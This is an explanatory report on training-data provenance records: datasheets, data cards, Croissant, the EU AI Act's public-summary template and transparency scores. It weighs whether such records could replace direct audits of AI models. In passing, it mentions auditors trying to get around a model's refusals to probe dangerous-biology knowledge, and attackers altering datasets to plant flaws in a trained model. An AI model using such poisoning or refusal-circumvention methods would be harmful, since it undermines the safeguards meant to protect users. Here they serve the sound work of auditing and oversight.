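# Training Data Provenance Records as a Tool for Overseeing AI Models

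## What is a provenance record, and what would it have to replace?

Developers train a large language model on very large amounts of text, code and other material, adjusting the model until it predicts that material well. A provenance record describes where this data came from, how the developer filtered it and in what proportions the developer mixed it. Records range from a page on a company's website to a database with an entry for every document. Authors and publishers want these records so they can find out whether a developer used their work. Because the data shapes what a model can do, a record might also help regulators and auditors (outside examiners who assess a model's risks) judge a model that they cannot examine directly.

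It is hard for auditors to get permission to examine a model directly. Developers closely guard a model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine its responses, partly because a thief could run the model without any safeguards. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes outside evaluators who can often only send a model questions and read its answers, in one case for less than a week. A provenance record exposes far less than the weights do. Whether it could replace direct examination depends on how fully it documents the way a corpus was made, and on what an auditor would otherwise learn from the model.

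### How developers build a corpus

The corpus is all the data a model trains on. Developers measure it in tokens, the units that a program called a tokenizer splits text into before the model processes it. A common word is usually one token and a rare word several. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) counts about 8.1 trillion tokens in 36.5 trillion bytes of English web text, or about four and a half characters per token. The count depends on the tokenizer. *Olmo 3* reports 5.93 trillion tokens in its final training mix, while *SwaFlow* (2026), which processed the same data with a different tokenizer, reports 6.35 trillion. For the code in the mix, the two counts are 409 billion and 521 billion.

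Olmo 3 is a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which releases its data and code along with the weights, so every step in building the corpus is open to view. In the first step, collection, the institute used 104 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, containing 252.6 billion documents. It also ran its own crawler, a program that visits web pages and copies them, to gather academic papers. Choices about what to collect are more final than later ones because, as *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (Paris, 2026) points out, no filter can recover a page that the crawler never fetched.

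The next step is filtering, which removes documents by rule or by classifier (a small model that sorts documents into categories). The institute removed spam and adult sites, pages that were too short, too long or too repetitive, and pages not in English. About 15% of the documents remained. Such rules can change what a model learns. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the company Reflection tested a standard set of quality filters on the mathematical, scientific and programming pages it had selected for its Beam model. The filters would have removed 80 to 88% of the tokens in each field, so Reflection wrote separate rules for each.

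Removing duplicate web pages shrank the Olmo 3 collection again, from 38.7 billion documents to 9.7 billion. Most of the removed documents were exact copies. The institute then removed near-copies, such as the same article on two sites with different headers, and finally cut long passages that were repeated across the remaining pages.

Mixing determines how much of each source the model trains on. The institute sorted its web pages into 24 topics and 20 grades of quality, trained many tiny models on different blends, and used their scores to choose the proportions. It discarded the poorest pages and repeated the best up to seven times. Web text fell from 8.14 trillion tokens in the pool to 4.51 trillion in the mix, while code rose from 137 billion to 409 billion, so the model trained on the average piece of code about three times. In Beam, repetition on a larger scale turned 13.7 trillion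 distinct tokens into 23.8 trillion training tokens. "Size of the corpus" can mean either number, so a record needs both to show the repetition.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the corpus token by token. It took about 47 days for the larger Olmo 3 model, including two shorter final stages on selected material. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves. The model trains on worked examples, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and then through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Reflection generated more than 100 million such attempts for Beam. These attempts are also training data, but a list of sources would miss them because no website or publisher supplied them. A record of reinforcement learning would have to cover the tasks and the rules for reward.

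### An invented corpus

Every real corpus has its own peculiarities, and few corpora are public. An invented corpus makes it easier to see what a given record would include and omit.

| Source | Tokens (trillions) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Public datasets: web text | 6.0 | 50.0% |
| Public datasets: code | 0.9 | 7.5% |
| Public datasets: forum posts | 0.1 | 0.8% |
| The developer's own crawl of 20 million domains | 4.0 | 33.3% |
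| Licensed material | 0.5 | 4.2% |
| Synthetic data (text generated by another AI model) | 0.5 | 4.2% |
| Total | 12.0 | 100% |

The table counts each document once, and by that count the corpus is a little smaller than Beam's. If the developer trained on the forum posts five times and everything else once, the posts' share of training would rise from 0.8% to 4%.

Before training, the developer also removed documents on dangerous biology, meaning material that could help someone make or spread a pathogen. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested two such filters to see whether removing this material makes openly released models safer. The stricter filter used a list of blocked terms and removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents.

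### Four levels of record

The least detailed record is a public summary, such as the one the EU AI Act requires. For the invented corpus, it might name the main public datasets, mention a web crawl, licensed works and synthetic data, and say that the developer filtered the data for safety. A reader would learn what kinds of sources were used, but not whether a particular website was included.

A confidential file for a regulator can contain much more detail because competitors will not read it. Charnock and colleagues outline three levels of detail that a developer might give an evaluator about its data. The lowest level covers the topics and websites excluded and the hazardous subjects that remain. The middle level adds an estimate of how much hazardous material got past the filters. The highest level includes exact proportions, the full filtering procedure, the methods for making synthetic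 data, and permission to run supervised searches. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) would also include who approved the training run and which sources received a waiver from the usual rules. A regulator could use such a file to see how the developer defined "dangerous biology" and how much the filter removed.

A complete list of documents with their processing history has an entry for each document, recording where it came from and when, which filters it passed, and how often the model saw it. At the average document length in one recent open corpus, about 1,360 tokens, the list for 12 trillion tokens would have nearly nine billion entries. Reflection built something close to this for Beam. Before training began, the company fixed the entire sequence of pretraining data, with each stretch of tokens traceable to its source document, and checked the sources and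 proportions. Its published report gives the mixture as five broad categories, so at least one company holds a far more detailed record than it has chosen to publish.

The fullest record is the corpus itself. An auditor who holds it can search for a name, count the documents on a subject or rerun the biology filter. Auditors can also be given partial access. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes full access from access to a sample and from membership queries, in which someone submits a document and learns only whether the corpus contains it.

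Even the corpus does not prove that a given model was trained on it. Computers round numbers as they add, and different chips add in different orders, so an outsider who repeats the training gets slightly different weights and cannot tell whether rounding or undisclosed data caused the difference. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, removed this ambiguity for one small model. They made the arithmetic come out identically on different hardware and published the data, their order and regular snapshots of the model. Anyone can replay any one of its 80,957 training steps and compare the results exactly, though checking the whole run would take many volunteers.

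### Access to the model

An auditor with black-box access can only send a model inputs and read its outputs. White-box access also lets the auditor inspect and modify the model's weights and its activations, the intermediate values it computes while handling an input. Grey-box access falls between the two and might show the auditor the probability the model assigns to each possible next token. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) distinguish these from "outside-the-box" access, their term for access to documentation, training data, code and the developer's own test results. Provenance records are a form of outside-the-box access.

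Internal transparency is a wider term that covers evidence taken directly from the model and its training process: weights, activations, checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) and training code. Code is a borderline case. Casper and colleagues class it with documentation, but an auditor who can run it is examining the process itself, whereas someone reading a record has only the developer's description.

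Suppose an auditor wants to know whether the model trained on the invented corpus can help with dangerous biology. With black-box access, the auditor can ask it in many phrasings and try to get around its refusals. With white-box access, the auditor can also train the model a little further to see whether suppressed knowledge resurfaces, or look for that knowledge in the activations. All of these tests examine the finished model, including the effects of post-training and of any unrecorded accidents. A record would have to replace that evidence, and it can do so only by inferring that the model should lack the knowledge because the filter removed the documents.

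However, some facts leave no trace in a model. Shen and colleagues note that no amount of questioning a model will reveal whether people consented to the use of their data or whether the developer accurately reported its labellers' pay.

### Three claims and four conditions

People who favour provenance records may be making any of three claims, and the evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

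The boldest claim is substitution, meaning that for some risk, a regulator with the record but no access to the model would reach the same decision as a regulator with access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues against this. It holds that an audit needs at least black-box access because such access yields concrete evidence about the particular system.

Triage, a more modest use of records, means using them to choose which models to inspect more closely, so that scarce auditors spend their time where the data look worrying. Charnock and colleagues already propose matching the depth of access to the risk, with light checks for a minor update and white-box access for a large gain in capability. A record could be one more input to that choice. It would not have to show whether a model is safe, but a dangerous model with an unremarkable record would escape closer inspection.

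The third claim is that records add to what inspection finds. Casper and colleagues argue that knowing about the data helps auditors design tests, gives them clues and lets them trace a fault to its source. This claim is the easiest of the three to defend, but it doesn't support replacing inspection with records, because auditors must still be able to follow up the clues. Current proposals for audits fit this claim best. In Charnock and colleagues' scheme, fuller information comes with deeper access to the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which defines four levels of assurance, pairs samples of training data with grey-box access. Neither scheme lets a developer offer more information in exchange for less access, or vice versa.

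Substitution holds only if a record meets four conditions together.

| Condition | How the invented corpus could fail it | Questions that test it |
|---|---|---|
| Truth: the record is accurate and complete | The developer leaves a collection of pirated books off the list | What have copyright disputes revealed that published summaries did not? Can an outsider check that a record is true? |
| Detail: it contains the facts that matter for the risk | The record mentions a biology filter but not what the filter removed | What do datasheets and data cards record, and how complete are they in practice? What does the EU AI Act make developers publish, and what have they published? |
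| Prediction: those facts foretell the model's behaviour | The filter worked as described, and the model can still help with dangerous biology | Which properties of training data predict how a model behaves? When does a true description of the data fail to predict the model? |
| Use: someone can act on it | A regulator holds the file but lacks the staff to analyse it or the power to respond | What do California and China require, and how far can a state compel disclosure? What do auditors find with the data, and what do they find with the model? |

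A provenance record is accurate if it lists everything that went into the model and nothing else. Shen and colleagues judge it much harder to verify that nothing is missing than to verify that the listed data was used, because a checker has to know what missing data to look for. Even honest developers can fall short of this standard. The Allen Institute, for example, describes the training mixes it released as reconstructions of what its models saw.

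Documentation of training data can omit small details, even for an open corpus. *SwaFlow* found that the Olmo 3 web data, one of the most open corpora in existence, marked certain repeated passages for removal but left them in and did not explain how to remove them. The marked passages appeared in 14.3% of the documents but made up under 2% of the text. In a public summary, a phrase like "filtered for dangerous biology" hides more, because it could describe filters that remove different amounts of data. *Deep Ignorance* applied two filters to the data for the last part of pretraining. One removed 9.36% of the documents, while the other, which checked flagged documents a second time, removed 4.96%.

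Whether a provenance record can predict a model's behavior is a central question for a safety regulator, but it matters less to a copyright holder, whose complaint is about what data went into the model. Research on bias gives a reason to doubt that it can. Shen and colleagues argue that a developer can correct for a skewed dataset during training, so a representative dataset is neither necessary nor sufficient for an unbiased model.

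Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, objects that knowing what a dataset contains gives little insight into why the developer chose that data, let alone how anyone might contest the choice. This objection applies most strongly to public summaries, because a regulator with a confidential file can ask the developer for its reasons, provided the law obliges the developer to answer.

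The weaker claims relax some of these conditions. Triage needs only rough prediction, and a record that supplements inspection can be incomplete, because the auditor will test the model anyway. The requirement that the record be true is hard to relax for triage. If a high share of hazardous documents triggers an inspection, a developer who wants to avoid one has a reason to misreport that share.

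## What do datasheets and data cards record, and how complete are they in practice?

Researchers designed standard forms for describing training data years before any law required developers to describe it. A regulator who asks for a provenance record today may well receive something modelled on one of these forms. The designers mostly had in mind engineers choosing a dataset for a project, and the forms omit some facts that an auditor of a large model would need.

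### The main formats

The best-known form of dataset documentation is the datasheet. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) borrowed the idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet listing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Its roughly 50 questions cover why the creators made the dataset, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, what it is suitable for, how they distribute it and who maintains it. If the data concerns people, the creators should also state whether those people knew about the collection, whether they consented and whether they can withdraw consent later, none of which a test of the model could reveal.

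A datasheet asks whether the creators kept the raw data and whether the cleaning software is available. With both, an auditor of the invented corpus could rerun the biology filter and read what it removed. But Gebru and colleagues state that a datasheet is not meant for tracking provenance or versions and does not prove what a dataset contains. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) points out that the maintenance questions do not specifically address security, although anyone who can alter a dataset unnoticed can plant documents that give the trained model a flaw of their choosing.

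The data statement is a form for documenting language data, and its distinctive fields describe the people who produced and labelled the text. In *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing*, Bender and Friedman (2018) proposed recording the age, gender, ethnicity, native language and social class of both the writers or speakers and the annotators. They worried that developers build systems on one population's language and then use them on another's. Basic facts were often missing at the time. Bender and Friedman cite two surveys of conference papers in which 33% and 81% of the papers did not name the language they studied, which always appeared to be English. They wrote for both technologists and policymakers, and proposed a full data statement for each new dataset and a summary of 60 to 100 words for every paper that uses it.

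Bender and Friedman concede that nobody can fill in most of the demographic fields for a corpus scraped from millions of websites. Two other fields suit such a corpus better. The curation rationale explains which texts the creators chose and why, and the provenance appendix reproduces the data statements of any older datasets included in the new one. *A Guide for Creating and Documenting Language Datasets with Data Statements* (McMillan-Major and Bender, 2024) sets out the third version of the data statement, which has 17 elements and moves the documentation of source datasets up to fourth place. This version also adds preprocessing, limitations, distribution and maintenance, so the data statement now resembles the datasheet.

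*Data Cards* (Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson, 2022) reports two years of work inside a company with 12 product and research teams, which produced 22 cards and a template with 31 themes based on recurring questions. The cards' intended readers include reviewers and subject experts who may never touch the dataset but have a say in its use. Their position is closer to a regulator's than that of the engineer Gebru and colleagues had in mind. Participants in the studies also wanted to know whether a fact was missing from a card because the company considered it proprietary or because nobody knew it. An auditor needs to know this too, since it is possible to demand proprietary information but not a fact that nobody recorded.

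In 2024, the industry consortium MLCommons launched Croissant, a machine-readable format for describing datasets. A Croissant file lists a dataset's licence and creators, the location of each data file, and the structure and meaning of the fields inside (Akhtar, Benjelloun and colleagues, *Croissant*, 2024). Hosting platforms can generate much of this automatically. Gebru and colleagues opposed automating datasheets because they wanted creators to reflect as they answered the questions. Croissant gives up that benefit, but it can include a checksum, a short code computed from a file's contents that changes if anyone alters the file. Someone who holds the data can use the checksum to confirm that it is the data described in the record, which they cannot do with the prose formats.

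All four formats describe datasets, but mixture is a property of a training run. Even if the developer of the invented corpus filled out a perfect form for every source, the forms would not show that the model saw the forum posts five times. The formats also have no natural place for the tasks and reward rules of reinforcement learning. A regulator who wants those facts has to ask for them separately.

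### What early audits found

C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, shows what documentation can miss. Google researchers made it by filtering a single snapshot of Common Crawl, and Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) later supplied the missing documentation in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* by examining the data itself. They found a surprising amount of text from patents and US military websites, machine-translated pages, and questions from benchmarks used to test language models. A model trained on the test questions can score well without having the ability the test is supposed to measure.

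Outside researchers also examined the text that C4's filters had removed. C4's makers had discarded every page containing a word from a list of obscene and sexual terms. This rule removed about 42% of the documents that a classifier labeled as African American English and 32% of those labeled as Hispanic-aligned English, but only about 6% of those labeled as white-aligned English. The makers had described the rule accurately, but their description did not reveal this effect. The researchers could find it only because they had access to the removed documents.

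C4 has since also been used as a substitute for corpora that nobody outside a company can see. Hugging Face's *Training Data Transparency in AI* gives the example of *The Washington Post*, which analysed C4 because it could not analyse the data behind ChatGPT, and calls such approximations necessary but insufficient. They can show what web text tends to contain, but not which text a particular developer kept.

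Licences are easier to record than social effects, but records of them have also been poor. MIT's *Transparency is often lacking in datasets used to train large language models* (2024) describes how information about origins and permitted uses is lost as people combine datasets into collections and then recombine the collections. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, a group of legal and machine-learning researchers, measured this loss in *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023). They traced more than 1,800 text datasets back to their creators and compared the original licences with those on popular hosting sites. The sites omitted the licence more than 70% of the time, and error rates exceeded 50%. More than half of the invented corpus comes from public datasets, so if its developer copied the licence fields from a hosting site, the record could be badly wrong even if the developer was honest.

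Even a correct entry can go out of date. *Consent in Crisis* (2024), from the same initiative, examined 14,000 web domains that supply common training corpora. Within about a year, website owners had barred crawlers from at least 5% of C4's tokens, and from at least 28% of the tokens from its most important and actively maintained sources. A record that lists a source as open to crawlers therefore needs to include the date this was checked as well as the date of the crawl.

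Model cards are the most widespread kind of AI documentation. *Right the docs* (2023) explains that they describe a trained model and its performance, whereas datasheets and data statements describe what went into it. Many model cards nonetheless have a section on training. *What's Documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) analysed 32,111 cards on the hosting site Hugging Face. Only 44.2% of models had a card, according to the summary of that study in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026). People who wrote cards filled in the training section most consistently and most often neglected environmental impact, limitations and evaluation. Hugging Face hosts hobby projects alongside commercial releases, so the 44.2% is a poor guide to how often the large developers that most concern regulators publish cards.

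### What the largest developers disclose

For those companies, the best evidence is an annual scorecard. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, 20 of which concern data. Twelve of the 20 cover how data was acquired, including the main public datasets, licensed works and synthetic data, and three cover how it was processed. The other five cover what the index calls data properties: total size, the mix of languages, the mix of subject areas, whether an outside party has direct access to the data, and whether the description is detailed enough for someone else to replicate the corpus.

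| Company | Data acquisition | Data properties |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 100% | 100% |
| AI21 Labs | 92% | 0% |
| Writer | 58% | 40% |
| Google | 33% | 0% |
| Meta | 33% | 20% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 0% |
| Alibaba | 17% | 20% |
| DeepSeek | 17% | 20% |
| Amazon | 17% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 8% | 0% |
| Midjourney, Mistral, xAI | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 31% | 15% |

Data properties had the lowest average of any area that the index reports separately. Without IBM, the average would be about 8%. AI21 Labs disclosed almost everything about where its data came from but nothing that would let a reader work out the mixture, so the two columns need to be read separately. That might be a good record for a copyright holder, but a safety regulator would not know how much of the data came from each source.

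The scores were low even though the standard was fairly lenient. Companies had to name only their five largest sources of each kind, and a company could generally earn a point by explaining that a contract prevented disclosure. Only IBM named its licensed sources, although the press had reported on licensing deals for years. None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used to advertise its model. Dodge and colleagues had found this kind of overlap in C4 four years earlier.

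It is harder to tell whether disclosure is getting worse. The average score across all 100 indicators rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. But 55 of the 2025 indicators were new, only nine were unchanged, and Wan and colleagues made several stricter, so much of the fall may come from a harder test. Other signs do point to a real decline. Only seven companies agreed to submit reports, down from 14 the year before, and some withdrew information they had once published. About half of the companies described the stages of training and the aim of each, fewer than in earlier editions.

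The scores also depend on how much effort goes into the reports. Wan and colleagues compiled reports for the six companies that did not submit one, and companies that wrote their own scored considerably higher. After seeing their first scores, companies sent corrections and clarifications that raised the average by almost ten points, so some of the missing information was evidently available to anyone who asked for it. The scores also describe flagship models from the first half of 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, which have since been replaced.

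Wan and colleagues attribute the secrecy partly to copyright lawsuits, which make it risky to reveal what a corpus contains. Lawsuits can't fully explain it, because the companies all work in the same legal climate and their scores range from 0% to 100%. Wan and colleagues conclude that organisational choice is a core factor. This is mildly encouraging for substitution, because a company that has chosen not to publish its mixture may still have it on file, as Reflection did for Beam, and a regulator with legal powers could ask for it. But the index measures disclosure, so IBM's perfect score does not establish that its disclosures are true.

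### A corpus with full documentation

Models that anyone can download are often no better documented than those that are not publicly released. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the description of its training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI requires. Elsewhere in the report, Mozilla praises an exception, a national model from a Swiss public consortium that released the weights, data and training code.

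That model is Apertus, which two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released in September 2025. Its technical report, *Apertus* (2025), says the developers trained it on 15 trillion tokens, somewhat more than in the invented corpus. The data covers over 1,800 languages, and about 40% of it is in languages other than English. The developers used only openly available data and published the scripts that prepared it. A script records filtering more exactly than a written description does, because other people can run it and see which documents are kept.

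Websites use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers which pages to leave alone. If a site had started refusing crawlers, the Apertus team also removed its pages from older crawls. Outsiders can check this step in the processing code, whereas a datasheet would have had only a sentence about it.

Apertus and Olmo 3 show that full documentation is technically feasible for trillions of tokens. They are less informative about what a typical company could publish, because public or non-profit institutions built both, largely from material they could show to anyone. A company that trains on licensed books or its users' conversations cannot release the text, but it could still release its scripts, its counts for each source and its filter results. IBM's scores suggest that a commercial developer can come close to full documentation.

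### Orr's objection

Even if every developer published such a record, Orr thinks a great deal would still be missing. Orr argues that people build datasets by trial and error, with early decisions affecting later stages, but that the documentation written afterwards presents the process as a clean, linear story. Readers cannot see where someone could have chosen differently, so they have nothing to contest. Orr gives the example of web crawlers. Outsiders do not know how the crawlers of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI discover pages or decide which to fetch first, though research on other crawlers suggests that such choices can favour older, well-linked, English-language institutional sites.

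The formats' designers wanted creators to record their reasons, so it is only partly fair to criticize the formats for leaving reasons out. A datasheet begins with the dataset's purpose, and if a sample is unrepresentative, the creators should explain why. The curation rationale is the first field of the original data statement. Gebru and colleagues wanted creators to read the questions before collecting any data and answer them as the work went on, and Pushkarna and colleagues wanted teams to write the card alongside the dataset. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats the datasheet as the place to record why someone altered or kept doubtful entries, so that the next user does not have to work it out from the processing history.

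Practice supports Orr's view more than the instructions do. Even the first examples were written retrospectively. Gebru and colleagues wrote their sample datasheets for two well-known datasets years after the datasets appeared, and Bender and Friedman put together their case studies afterwards, in conversation with the curators. When Gebru and colleagues tried their questions on product teams, the teams tended to avoid the legal and ethical ones if they were grouped in one section. The designers spread these questions through the form and, after advice from lawyers, replaced direct questions about legal compliance with factual ones, which suggests that people in companies are more willing to record what they did than to defend it.

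The obvious remedy is for staff to keep a log as they work, recording the alternatives they considered and the test results they used to choose between them. Parts of such a log already exist in the Olmo 3 team's experiments with tiny models and in Reflection's test of standard quality filters. In both cases, the reason for the choice is a measurement that others could repeat, so it is harder to rewrite afterwards than a statement of good intentions.

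When the concern is a model's behaviour, a better reply to Orr is that reasons are often the wrong thing to look for. A model learns from the documents it sees, regardless of why its developers chose them. C4's makers had an innocent reason for their word list, and recording that reason in more detail would not have exposed the damage to African American English, because there is no sign that they knew about the damage. Dodge and colleagues found it by counting documents. Similarly, an auditor checking the biology filter on the invented corpus would learn more from a sample of the removed and surviving documents than from the minutes of the meeting that approved the filter.

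Orr's objection still holds when the dispute is about the choice itself. A community whose dialect a filter has removed may want to know whether the developer noticed and what the alternative would have required. It cannot learn either from the corpus, nor can a regulator use the corpus to decide whether the developer was careless or unlucky. The regulator needs a log that the developer kept before anyone asked for it.

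## What does the EU AI Act make developers publish, and what have they published?

The EU AI Act makes one kind of provenance record compulsory, although no law requires developers to fill in a datasheet. Article 53(1)(d) requires any company that offers a general-purpose AI model (one that can perform a wide range of tasks) in the EU to publish a summary of the content it used for training. This duty began on 2 August 2025 and covers open-source models. The AI Office, the European Commission body that enforces the Act's rules on these models, supplied a template for the summary. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, developers must use it.

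The European Commission designed the public summary of training data mainly to help people enforce their rights. Its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) puts copyright holders first among the people the summary should serve, followed by people whose personal data developers used, companies that build products on a model, researchers, and business customers. Safety comes up only briefly, where the Commission hopes that researchers will examine the risks and harms associated with the data. The Commission required specific details only where people need them to exercise their rights under EU law. A summary could therefore serve its main purpose well and still be of little use to a safety regulator, even though it is the only record of training data that the Act guarantees to the public.

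### The template filled in for the invented corpus

The template has three parts, covering general information, the data sources and how the developer processed the data. Suppose the developer of the invented corpus is a large company, and each of the corpus's three public sources is a single dataset. Suppose also that the company answers every compulsory question truthfully but gives no optional information.

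| Part of the template | Honest minimum answer | What a reader would not learn |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 Size and type of data | Text, more than 10 trillion tokens, with a general description of its content and languages | The actual figure of 12 trillion |
| 2.1 Public datasets | The names of the web and code datasets, with links, and a general description of the rest | The name of the forum dataset, and the size of all three |
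| 2.2 Private datasets | Licensed data: yes, text | Who licensed it, what it contains and how much there is |
| 2.3 The developer's own crawl | The crawler's name, purpose and behaviour, the dates, the kinds of site, and a list of 2 million domains | The other 18 million domains, and which pages the developer used |
| 2.4 User data | No | |
| 2.5 Synthetic data | Yes, text, and the name of the model that generated it | How much there is |
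| 2.6 Other sources | A description of any examples and ratings that people wrote for post-training | How much there is |
| 3.1 Copyright opt-outs | The measures for respecting them | |
| 3.2 Illegal content | A general description of the measures for removing it | The biology filter |

Developers report the size of their text data by choosing one of three bands: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. Maynard compared the summaries available in July 2026 in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* and found that a model with 3 billion parameters was in the same band as frontier systems. The bands separate a small or old corpus from a modern one, but they cannot rank modern corpora by size, because 12 trillion and 50 trillion tokens both fall in the top band.

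Developers must name a public dataset only if it is "large", which the Commission defines as more than 3% of all the public data of its kind in the corpus. The invented corpus contains 7 trillion tokens of public text, so the threshold is 0.21 trillion. The web and code datasets exceed it, but the forum posts have only 0.1 trillion tokens, or 1.4%, so the developer can cover them with a general description. The developer could still leave them unnamed after training on them five times, because the Commission measures a dataset by its size after filtering and the template has no question about repetition. At the average document length used earlier, a public dataset of 150 million documents could go unnamed in a corpus of this size.

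For licensed data, the template requires developers to disclose only that they used it and its modality (text, images, audio or video). The European Commission reasons that the copyright holders signed the contracts and so already know about the use. That makes sense for copyright, but it doesn't help in assessing the biology risk, because a developer would give the same answer whether the half-trillion licensed tokens were novels or a complete archive of virology journals.

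The most revealing requirement is that developers list the top 10% of the domains they scraped themselves, ranked by the amount of content taken from each. For a crawl of 20 million domains, that means listing 2 million. A small or medium-sized firm may stop at 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower, so for the same crawl it could list just one domain in 20,000. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that developers tell copyright holders on request whether they used an unlisted domain. Ranking by volume also makes big general sites more likely to be listed than small specialist ones.

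This question does not cover pages that somebody else crawled. Common Crawl and datasets made from it count as public datasets, so for the 6 trillion tokens of public web text, half of the invented corpus, the developer names the dataset but does not list the domains. A reader can download and inspect the dataset if the developer has identified the right version.

The summary must cover every stage of training, including post-training. Its synthetic data category includes text from other AI models and AI judgements used to help align a new model. Its "other sources" category includes data that people produce for reinforcement learning. The model's own attempts at tasks don't fit well in either category. Like datasheets, the summary has no field for the tasks or the reward rules.

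The biology filter falls outside the question on "removal of illegal content", where developers describe their blocklists, keywords and classifiers. The Commission restricts that question to material that is illegal under EU law, such as terrorist content, and excludes ordinary data selection. Most research on pathogens is legal, so removing it counts as selection. One other question might cover the filter. A developer that used only part of a large public dataset must indicate its general approach to choosing that part. "We filtered for quality and safety" would probably be enough, and it would fit either of the two filters in *Deep Ignorance*. No equivalent question covers the developer's own crawl.

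The Commission also states that developers need not disclose the exact mix of their sources, which it regards as a trade secret. Nobody could work out each source's share of the invented corpus from its summary. Because of how the Commission designed the template, even an honest summary fails the detail condition for the question of whether the model can help with dangerous biology.

### What the AI Office can obtain in confidence

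Besides publishing the summary, developers must keep technical documentation, whose contents Annex XI of the Act sets out. The Code of Practice, a set of voluntary commitments that many large developers have signed, provides a Model Documentation Form for this. Articles 91 to 93 and 101 give the Commission powers to investigate and fine. The AI Office can use these powers to demand documentation, run evaluations and request access to frontier models (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). The powers apply wherever a company has its headquarters, and refusing a request for information is enough for a fine (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

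The Act therefore provides for three kinds of evidence: a summary for everyone, documentation for the regulator, and the model itself if the regulator asks for it. Meeting one requirement does not exempt a developer from the others, so even a developer with excellent documentation can still face an evaluation. The drafters evidently expected records to add to inspection rather than replace it.

In practice the scheme may work differently, because documentation is routine and evaluation takes effort. The unit with these powers had 36 people in July 2026. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a running tally kept at Trinity College Dublin, listed 126 published or missing summaries in early December. A unit of that size is unlikely to test every model thoroughly, so the Office will probably see only documentation for many models. Documentation would then replace evaluation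 by default, or at best help the Office choose which models to evaluate.

The Office would need the confidential file for triage, because the public summary would not let it tell the invented corpus apart from one whose developer had never filtered for biology.

The Office's power to test a model also makes the developer's records more credible, even when the Office doesn't use that power. A developer who falsely reports removing all dangerous biology from its training data risks an evaluation finding that knowledge in the model. Tax authorities rely on the same effect when they accept most returns without an audit. Records can therefore be more useful to a regulator who could inspect the model than to one who could not, which weakens the case for giving up access in exchange for better records.

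The public summary gets less of this protection. The European Commission expects developers to report accurately and in good faith. The AI Office may check that they have filled in the template correctly, but it will not check whether particular works were in the corpus. An evaluation that detects dangerous knowledge would not normally reveal that a developer had left a few web domains off its list.

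### The first summaries and their grades

OpenAI, Google and Mistral all released new models in the EU in the four months after the duty took effect, but none had published a meaningful summary of their training data by December 2025, according to Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025). OpenAI and Google had only put very brief descriptions of their data in their model cards.

Blankvoort and colleagues searched again in January 2026. They first checked Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI and found no summaries. They then found four from open-source projects. They also decided to assess a file accompanying Microsoft's Phi-4 model, which followed the template's structure but wasn't labelled as a summary.

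The researchers broke the template down into 242 metrics to grade the five documents. Each metric was a small question, such as whether the developer had given its name. An answer earned one point, half a point or nothing, weighted by the question's importance. The metrics covered six qualities, which the researchers combined into two scores. The transparency score covers clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness. The usefulness score covers accessibility and comprehension, and is meant to show whether someone could act on the information.

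| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 93% | 97% |
| Bielik v3 11B Instruct | SpeakLeash (Poland) | 88% | 71% |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87% | 95% |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | 83% | 86% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33% | 25% |

The Phi-4 file omitted some sections, and its response to a question about the use of public data was a statement that Microsoft follows the laws on personal information. Bielik lost marks because its developers referred readers to outside papers for details of their public datasets. The method is good at catching problems like these, which are easy to see on the page.

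High grades are harder to interpret. Bria AI's summary scored 95% for usefulness, although readers learn little from it about what the data contains. The company trained its model only on licensed data, for which the template requires almost nothing, and Blankvoort and colleagues leave out questions that do not apply. They also counted optional fields as compulsory to reward developers who volunteer information, so a summary can meet the legal minimum and still lose marks. The grades therefore measure good documentation and are only a rough guide to compliance.

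The scoring also had weaknesses. One researcher scored each document and a second checked the result, and they recorded no disagreements. This is weaker evidence of reliability than two people scoring independently. The researchers chose the weights themselves and had not yet tested the framework with copyright holders, developers or regulators. They acknowledge the lack of testing and expect to revise the method.

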